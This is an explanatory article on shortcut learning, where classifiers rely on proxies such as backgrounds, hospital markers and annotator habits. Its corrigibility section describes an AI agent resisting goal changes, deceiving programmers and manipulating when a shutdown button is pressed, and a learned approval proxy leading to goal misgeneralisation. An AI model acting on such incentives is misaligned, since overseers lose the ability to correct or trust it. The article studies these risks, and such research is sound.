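# Shortcut learning when a proxy coincides with the intended concept in training data

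## Two rules that fit the same labels

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model succeeds at its training task by relying on a cue that its makers did not intend. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass under them, and it will be right as long as the cows are on grass. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image and text classifiers, but it can arise in any system that learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Some AI developers hope to use such examples to teach systems to accept human correction.

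### How a classifier learns, and how engineers test it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In supervised learning, people collect examples, label each with its correct category, and use them to train a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network guesses a label for each example, a loss function measures how far the guess is from the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the values to reduce that distance. After many rounds, the guesses agree with the labels. The network's decision rule is whatever function it now computes.

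Fitting the training labels is weak evidence that a network has learned a pattern, because a large network could memorise every example with its label. Engineers therefore shuffle the collected examples, train on one part and test on the rest, so that both parts come from the same source ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). A network that has only memorised its training examples does badly on this test, so a good score is evidence that it has found some pattern that holds across the source.

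The test score does not show which rule a model has learned. Let *f* be the intended rule and *g* some other rule, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* that the source produces. Every training or test example that fits *f* then also fits *g*, so the two rules have the same training loss and the same test score, however much data is collected from that source. Rules that nearly agree are almost as hard to tell apart. If they differ on a fraction ε of inputs, a test of *n* examples has probability (1 − ε)^*n* of containing no input on which they differ. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that probability is about 37%. If one such input does appear, it lowers *g*'s score by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like ordinary error.

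### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), a paper on learning from data with misleading correlations, gives the standard example as a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on labeled photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it had reduced its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

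Suppose every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. The *intended concept* is the category the labellers wanted the network to learn, here the kind of animal. A *proxy* is a different cue that agrees with the intended concept on the training data, here the colour of the ground. The photographs are *ambiguous data* because animal and ground always indicate the same label. A *conflict example* is an input on which they indicate different labels, such as a cow on sand. An *off-distribution* input is of a kind absent from the training data.

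| Photograph | Answer by animal | Answer by ground | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, by day | cow | cow | yes |
| Camel on sand, by day | camel | camel | yes |
| Cow on grass, at night | cow | cow | no |
| Cow on sand, by day | cow | camel | no |
| Camel on grass, by day | camel | cow | no |

The night photograph shows why "off-distribution" and "conflict" need to be separate terms. It is a new kind of input that a network might well misclassify, but only the conflict cases in the last two rows can show whether the network classifies by animal or by ground.

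Real systems fail in roughly this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of animal recognition in unfamiliar places, includes pictures of cows that recognition software identified correctly in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified on a beach, among waves or on a boat. Those failures alone could mean that the software relied on grass, or that it needed both the animal and a familiar setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review of many such cases by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, reports an error in the other direction, in which a network described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. The network's answer followed the proxy even though the intended concept was absent.

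Shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets helps hide the difference between the two rules. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a dataset drawn from NIST, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This makes for a fair test of memorisation, but it discards the record of how the data changed from one writer to the next, which could have separated a stable property from a coincidence. Similarly, if the animal photographs came from several countries and the cows in one of them stood on dry earth, a test on that country alone would expose the grass rule, while a test on a random mixture would dilute the evidence.

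### The nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define the idea precisely by sorting decision rules into sets, each inside the one before. They illustrate this with a small experiment in which a three-layer network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

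The outermost set contains all possible decision rules, most of them useless. For example, the rule "answer *star* whenever the picture contains a white pixel" fails even on the training data, because moons contain white pixels too. The next set in contains the rules that fit the training examples. A rule that fits them but fails the same-source test relies on what the review calls overfitting features. The third set contains the rules that also pass the same-source test. At least three rules do so for the stars and moons: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The innermost set is the intended solution, here classifying by shape, which also works on off-distribution tests.

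They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the same-source test and fails on off-distribution tests. Their network had learned one. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes.

A proxy is present in the data whether or not any model uses it. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it and fails on new kinds of input as a result. Networks trained on the same images can differ in whether they learn a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears in the image.

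Nothing in the photographs marks the animal as the right answer and the ground as the wrong one. A soil scientist could use the same pictures to train a terrain classifier, and the animals would then be the proxy. The review acknowledges that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and that for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down, which is why they train models on examples instead.

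There is always more than one possible off-distribution test. In the published version of the article, Geirhos and colleagues show several and require the intended solution to pass all the relevant ones. Pictures with shapes of random size would defeat the rule that counts white pixels, but a network that relies on position could still classify them easily. Passing a test on one new kind of input therefore rules out only the proxies that conflict with the intended concept on that input.

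### Two neighbouring problems

Overfitting and shortcut learning both produce a network that looks better in training than in use, but engineers deal with them differently. A network that has memorised individual photographs does badly on new photographs from the same source, and training it on more photographs from that source usually helps. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them passes the same test, and more photographs of cows on grass don't correct it because they fit the grass rule too. Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large real-world datasets usually allow shortcuts. They describe the resulting errors as a failure to generalise in the intended direction. The network does generalise, but it applies the wrong rule to new inputs quite consistently.

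Mislabelled data is different. If an annotator marks some cows as camels, the animal rule scores worse in training, and a second annotator can find the mistakes by checking the labels. In the cow and camel collection every label is correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem, which is that certain photographs are missing.

Animal psychologists encountered this problem long before neural network researchers did. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, they lost their apparent ability to tell the colours apart. The story rests on a private communication from one researcher, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence, but it shows why more runs in the same maze would not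 have revealed which cue the rats were using.

### Corrigibility

The intended concept in the cow case is easy to name and check by eye. AI safety researchers would like to teach systems some concepts that are much harder to define, such as corrigibility.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term to the research literature in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist. Suppose an agent chooses whatever actions best serve some goal *U*, but its programmers meant to give it a different goal and now want to change it. After the change, the agent would no longer pursue *U*, which is a bad outcome as measured by *U*. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the change, and possibly to deceive the programmers about its goal.

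They set four minimum conditions for a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Obeying a shutdown button is only a small part of this, as a toy model by Soares and colleagues shows. The agent gets one payoff for doing its normal job while the button is unpressed and another for shutting down once someone presses it. If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. In both cases the agent shuts down promptly on every press, but the problem is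 what it does beforehand to influence whether people press the button. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined demonstrably met all their requirements.

Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word in what he calls its broadest possible sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, and make better decisions, that keep him informed and spare him unpleasant surprises, and that leave him in effective control of his resources. Such an agent turns off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that it turn off. Christiano thinks this preference is easy to predict and that a roughly corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. He adds that his discussion mostly applies on the training distribution and sets aside how reliably the learned predictor works elsewhere.

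Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, the opening essay of a series on making corrigibility an AI's only goal, argues that the various desirable behaviours come from one simple underlying property. His working description is of an agent that cautiously regards itself as a "flawed tool" and focuses on empowering its principal, the person it answers to, to fix its mistakes. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, likewise make the system's overriding objective to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control it. Unlike Christiano, Harms does not expect corrigibility to emerge by itself in systems that learn to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He also tried to turn his description into a formal measure, but has since added a note that the attempt failed catastrophically. He does expect existing methods to produce a fair imitation of corrigible behaviour,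 "at least within familiar settings", a qualification close to Christiano's.

The common ground is a disposition to keep humans informed and able to correct, change or shut down the system. People can label only what the system has done, but a disposition also covers what it would do in situations that have not come up.

### Labels for corrigibility

Training on corrigibility labels would start from records of an AI system's behaviour. In one record, a user might tell the system to stop halfway through a long computing job, and it stops and lists what it left unfinished. In another, it finishes the job anyway and apologises afterwards. In others, it notices that its activity log has stopped recording and either mentions it or keeps quiet. An overseer, either a person or another model, reads each record and marks it acceptable or not. The developers then train the system to behave more like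 it did in the accepted records, and test it on new situations from the same source.

The marks describe behaviour, and Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), notes in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that a behavioural property can only be verified by testing every input. He considers inspecting the model's internal workings instead, which requires knowing what corrigibility would look like there.

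A set of such records could have the same gap as the cow and camel photographs. The developers' intended rule is to keep humans informed and able to correct the system. Another rule, the approval proxy, is to do what the overseer will rate acceptable on the evidence the overseer sees, and it may fit every label equally well. An agent that had learned the wrong rule could keep all its skills in new situations but use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Which rule would a model trained on these labels learn, and how could its developers find out?

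## How proxies get into training data: backgrounds, hospitals and annotators

A proxy can match the training labels because of how people collected the examples, what the category looks like, or the habits of the people who wrote and labelled the examples. Researchers have documented all three in image and text classifiers, where the intended concept is simple enough that they can build tests in which the proxy predicts the wrong label.

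### Cameras that never move

*Recognition in Terra Incognita*, by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, uses pictures of cows on beaches as an illustration, but its main experiment uses photographs from camera traps. These are cameras that biologists fix in one spot and that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. All the photographs from one camera share the same scenery, and each location has its own mix of species. A network could therefore lower its training error by learning which species to expect against which background.

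The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with the animals sorted into 15 classes. They trained an image classifier on ten of the locations, then tested it on images the same ten cameras took on other days and on images from nine locations absent from the training data. Both test sets came from the same region and had a similar overall mix of species, so the main difference between them was the location. The classifier misclassified 19.06% of the images from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones.

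Training on more pictures from the same cameras improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In a version of the experiment with cropped images, accuracy was 80.6% when the researchers used a quarter of the pictures from each camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all.

It is less clear how much of the loss came from the scenery. When the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal, removing most of the background, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. This cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably accounted for some of it. But a new location also brings different lighting, a different camera and animals at other angles, and in one of the failures the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. The experiment measures how much accuracy a classifier loses at new locations, but it doesn't isolate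 the cue responsible. Researchers still use the photographs to measure that loss. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife across regions, tests its model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

### X-rays that identify their hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. Some of that difference was probably real, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because the software that labelled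 Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted an image as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used.

The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. On each hospital's images separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

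The combined score can be higher than the score for either collection alone because the combined test adds comparisons between hospitals. Based on the case counts in each collection, about 73% of the patient pairs that the AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried that rule, and it scored 0.861.

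A network can use the hospital as a proxy only if it can tell hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

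To test whether the pneumonia networks used this, the researchers varied how well the hospital predicted the label. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
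| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on familiar sources and the worse they did at Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730). Still, scores on familiar sources rose by up to 0.16 with no gain in detecting pneumonia elsewhere, which is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to predict the label.

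The networks had learned more than how to identify the hospital. The network trained on the original images from both sources did somewhat better at Indiana than the networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725, although the confidence intervals overlap. A shortcut can inflate a test score even when the model has also learned some of the intended concept.

A hospital also would not avoid the problem by training a network on its own images and using it only there. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia labels were more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later looked through the images by hand and found that this was easy because the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers and the archive stored the emergency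 department's images with the colours inverted.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the developers of several early published COVID-19 detectors had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" allows a system to learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

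The three researchers trained networks on a collection of this kind. Its positive images came from an online repository of X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and almost all its negative images came from a single American hospital. They also trained networks on a second collection that looked safer because its positive and negative images came from one region and one research team. Both sets of networks scored above 0.99 on new images from their own collection and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. Simpler networks had the same gap.

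DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to look for the cues. The maps often highlighted the left/right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Because saliency maps are only suggestive, the researchers also edited the images. In one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19, they replaced the marker with one from a negative image, and the network's log odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37. This is an almost 280-fold drop in the odds, though the network would still have called the image positive. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

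Removing the markers would not have solved the problem. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

An older and better-known example is the story of a neural network meant to find camouflaged tanks in photographs that learned to recognise the weather instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened, because the story usually comes without a source and its versions conflict. The tanks appear on sunny days in the version quoted in *Detecting Tanks* and on cloudy days in the one told in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*.

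### A cat with an elephant's skin

Better data collection can't remove every proxy. Elephants have wrinkled grey skin wherever anyone photographs them, so skin texture and body shape indicate the same label in almost any collection of unaltered animal pictures. To separate the two, researchers have to make images that don't occur in nature.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and his co-authors tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among responses that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose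 the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose the texture about 78% of the time.

Many researchers took this to mean that such networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion and find three faults in the images and the procedure:

- The elephant skin also carried colour and fragments of contour, so a network that answered "elephant" may have used something other than texture.
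- Style transfer covered the whole picture, background included, so there was much more of the texture cue than of the shape cue.
- The people in the study answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and suppressed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on the same 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage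 of accuracy on the originals.

| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
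| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. With modern training, the same network lost considerably less accuracy without local shape, and CLIP came close to human performance throughout. EfficientNet still relied heavily on local shape, so the improvement is not universal.

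The two experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network can recognise a cat by either its outline or its fur. Given an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, it will follow whichever cue is stronger in that image, which might well be the skin. If someone smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network can still use the outline and will lose little accuracy. It would therefore look biased towards texture in the first test and almost unaffected by its removal in the second. The faults in the cue-conflict images add to the disagreement, because a network that relies on small pieces of contour could find them in the elephant skin, and the test would count its answer as texture-based.

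The suppression test has weaknesses too. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. They also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such images probably contain several clear cues, so removing one reduces accuracy less than it would for other images.

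The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2019 paper's title. Convolutional networks with basic training depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, and they lose more accuracy than people when texture disappears. But this dependence varies with the training recipe and the subject matter, so it is not a fixed property of the architecture. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on aerial and satellite images, smoothing away texture substantially reduced performance on all five datasets they tried, while medical-image networks tended to depend more on colour. In a satellite image, texture may even be part of the intended concept, because a field is recognisable mostly by its surface.

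### What crowd workers write

Annotators can also introduce a proxy through the way they write examples. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second, called the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write hypotheses of each kind. Given "Two children are playing football in a park", a quick way to write a contradiction is "Nobody is outside".

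Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested how well such habits predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a classifier given only the second should do no better than chance, about one in three. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" were more common in contradictions, and general words such as "outdoors" were more common in hypotheses that followed from the first sentence. The researchers call these traces annotation artifacts. Systems given both sentences did noticeably worse on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so part of their apparent skill at inference probably came from the artifacts.

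Another proxy, word overlap, depends on both sentences. Someone who writes a sentence that follows from another often reuses its words, so overlap tends to go with the label "follows". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set on which the rule of answering "follows" when the words overlap fails half the time. An illustrative pair is "The nurse was phoned by the pilot" and "The nurse phoned the pilot", where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit of it. Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including the language model BERT, did well on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS they nearly always answered "follows", so they got most of the pairs with misleading overlap wrong.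 Such pairs are scarce in MultiNLI, so training did little to correct the overlap rule.

Researchers using newer methods still find these proxies. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose surface patterns in a dataset, each written as a short program that checks any sentence for the pattern. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples of the data, then test whether a trained classifier depends on them. With BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI, the method found the overlap and negation patterns again without being given them in advance. Of the ten patterns tested, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. Both models are small and old by present standards, so these results are better evidence that the flaws in the data persist than evidence about large chatbots.

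Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They found patterns that predicted which answer was preferred, but did not test whether any reward model uses them. Overseers who mark an AI system's behaviour as acceptable or not are annotators too, and their habits could create similar patterns in the labels.

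### Towels, camera angles and women's voices

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound in real recordings. For each target sound, they chose a second sound that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause or a woman's voice with the sound of liquid. They trained one classifier on clips in which the target always occurred with the second sound, then tested it on clips with and without the second sound. The score averages the classifier's accuracy on the target sound and on all other sounds, so guessing gives 0.5.

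| Target sound and companion | Score with companion | Score without companion |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, man's voice | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, woman's voice | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The first four drops are statistically significant. The liquid classifier did little better than guessing without the voice. The clock made no detectable difference to the dog classifier, even though the researchers had paired it with every dog in the training data.

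In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, they trained several of these models on two tasks and filmed each task from its own camera angle, so the angle identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. At test time, they paired each instruction with the other task's angle and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the angle.

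All the models were trained on the same demonstrations but behaved very differently. When the camera angles differed most, π0.5 and MiniVLA followed the angle in every crossed trial, and π0 did so in 99% of them. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than the π models, never did, but it carried out the instructed task in only 10% of crossed trials, against 62% of trials with the familiar pairing. Its failures on new inputs therefore did not come from following the proxy.

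The researchers repeated the test on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup went left and a green cup went right. With cup colour as the only proxy, a variant of SmolVLA with an older vision-language component followed the colour in 17.5% of crossed trials. The researchers then added a blue towel to the background of the purple-cup demonstrations and trained the variant again. It followed the colour and towel instead of the instruction in every crossed trial, but succeeded every time on the familiar combinations.

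### A cue that is present and a cue that the model uses

An audit of the training data can find a proxy, but it cannot show that a model trained on the data relies on it. In MultiNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether BERT uses such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model rewrite each sentence pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. BERT depended on several patterns associated with contradiction, while RoBERTa, trained on the same pairs, did not. In datasets of film reviews and similar texts labeled as positive or negative, neither the search for patterns nor the edits revealed one that the classifiers relied on.

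The same caution applies to the hospital study, which used separate networks to recognise the hospital and to diagnose pneumonia. The first network's almost perfect accuracy shows only that the X-rays contain information about the hospital. The evidence that the diagnostic networks used this information comes from the experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates.

Finding a cue inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Gerigk and colleagues changed the training of their robot models so that most stopped following the camera angle, but simple classifiers could still identify which task a picture belonged to from the models' internal visual representations.

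An audit can also miss a proxy that the model does use. The usual check is to test the model on data from somewhere else, but some proxies hold there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube, and Zech and colleagues note that such a model might even generalise well to other hospitals. It would fail on untreated patients in an emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own external test. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the training and external data, a network that could infer sex from the X-ray would keep some of its score for a reason unrelated to the lungs.

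Editing the inputs avoids this problem, but only for cues that someone has thought to edit. Mount Sinai's inverted colours went unnoticed until the researchers looked through the images by hand. Bolaños and colleagues removed every clip with laughter from one of their applause collections to rid it of the proxy. When they examined which parts of the recordings drove the classifier's decisions, they found crowd noise among them, and 21 of the 30 applause clips in that analysis had crowd-related tags.

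## Why training settles on the easier cue

The training loss does not distinguish between rules that fit every label, so which one the network learns depends largely on how the optimiser searches. It usually starts from small weights and adjusts them a little at a time, so a cue that reduces the loss quickly gains weight early. By the time a slower cue could make progress, there may be little loss left to reduce.

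### Two features and two weights

A minimal example has two numbers per input. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let every training input (*x*₁, *x*₂) be (4*y*, *y*), where *x*₁ is the proxy and *x*₂ is the intended feature. The data are ambiguous because either number alone predicts the label. A linear classifier with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

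Suppose the classifier trains on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−*y* × score)), which is large for confident mistakes and close to zero for confident correct answers. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single example, each step adds a multiple of *y* times the input, in proportion to the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label. Here *y* times the input is (4, 1) for both labels, so every step adds a multiple of (4, 1). If the weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 4:1 however long the classifier trains.

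In the conflict input (4, −1), the proxy indicates +1 and the intended feature indicates −1. A classifier with weights (4, 1) gives this input a score of 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, so it follows the proxy. The proxy is four times as large as the intended feature but contributes sixteen times as much to the score, because its size counts once when training sets the weight and again when the classifier applies it.

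Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so the preference comes only from their difference in scale. Recording the proxy in units four times as large would make every input (*y*, *y*). The weights would then be equal, and the score on the conflict input (1, −1) would be zero.

### What 1% of conflict examples changes

Now suppose 1% of the training inputs are (−4*y*, *y*), so the proxy is right 99% of the time and the intended feature is always right. A classifier gets both kinds of input right only if *w*₂ is more than four times the size of *w*₁. The direction that separates the labels by the widest margin is (0, 1), which gives the proxy no weight. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs that linear networks converge to this widest-margin solution when a linear rule can separate the data. With enough training,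 then, the classifier should end up using the intended feature.

However, it starts in nearly the same direction as before. The first step follows the average of *y* times the input, which is 0.99 × (4, 1) + 0.01 × (−4, 1) = (3.92, 1). The table gives approximate values for later steps, with a step size of 0.1. The conflict input (4, −1) has the label −1, so a negative score is correct.

| Steps | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Score on (4, −1) | Training accuracy |
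|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.7 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.44 | +3.6 | 99% |
| 1,600 | 0.67 | 2.7 | about 0 | rising from 99% to 100% |
| 18,000 | 0.58 | 5.8 | −3.5 | 100% |
| 4.9 million | 0.57 | 11.5 | −9.2 | 100% |

After 100 steps the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.05. The classifier now scores the ordinary examples confidently, so each of them has little further effect on the weights. Each conflict example has a strong effect, but there are few of them. The two groups' effects on *w*₁ cancel when the ordinary examples score about 4.6 in the right direction, the natural logarithm of the 99-to-1 odds that the proxy is right. From then on *w*₂ grows by at most 0.002 per step and takes about 1,500 more steps to outweigh the proxy.

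Early stopping is the common practice of ending training when results on held-out examples stop improving. In this example, accuracy on held-out data from the same source reaches 99% after one step and stays there for roughly 1,600 steps. An engineer who watches accuracy would stop during that period and keep a classifier that gets every conflict example wrong. The loss is still falling slowly, but a small improvement after a drop of more than 90% is easy to dismiss.

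Longer training reduces the classifier's relative reliance on the proxy but doesn't eliminate it. The weight *w*₁ settles at about 0.57, and its share of the total shrinks only because *w*₂ keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 18,000 steps the classifier gets every training example right, but it would still misclassify (16, −1), an input with a stronger proxy than any in the training data.

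### Simplicity bias

The linear classifier in this example gives the intended feature too little weight, and Shah and colleagues found networks that give it practically none. They study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. One threshold is enough if every positive example lies to the right of every negative one. If positive and negative examples alternate along a line in five bands, a pattern called a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

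Their image experiment places a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, although the digits are much easier to tell apart. GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

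The researchers trained four kinds of image network on the joined pictures, and all of them classified new pictures almost perfectly. They then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen picture, so that the replaced half carried no information about the label. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing on this task and 1 for a perfect ranking.

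| Network | Photograph randomised | Digit randomised |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Scrambling the photographs made no difference, but scrambling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. A table in the paper gives accuracies of about 50% under the heading for randomised photographs. This contradicts the text and the other results, so the heading is probably a mistake and the figures probably belong to the randomised digits.

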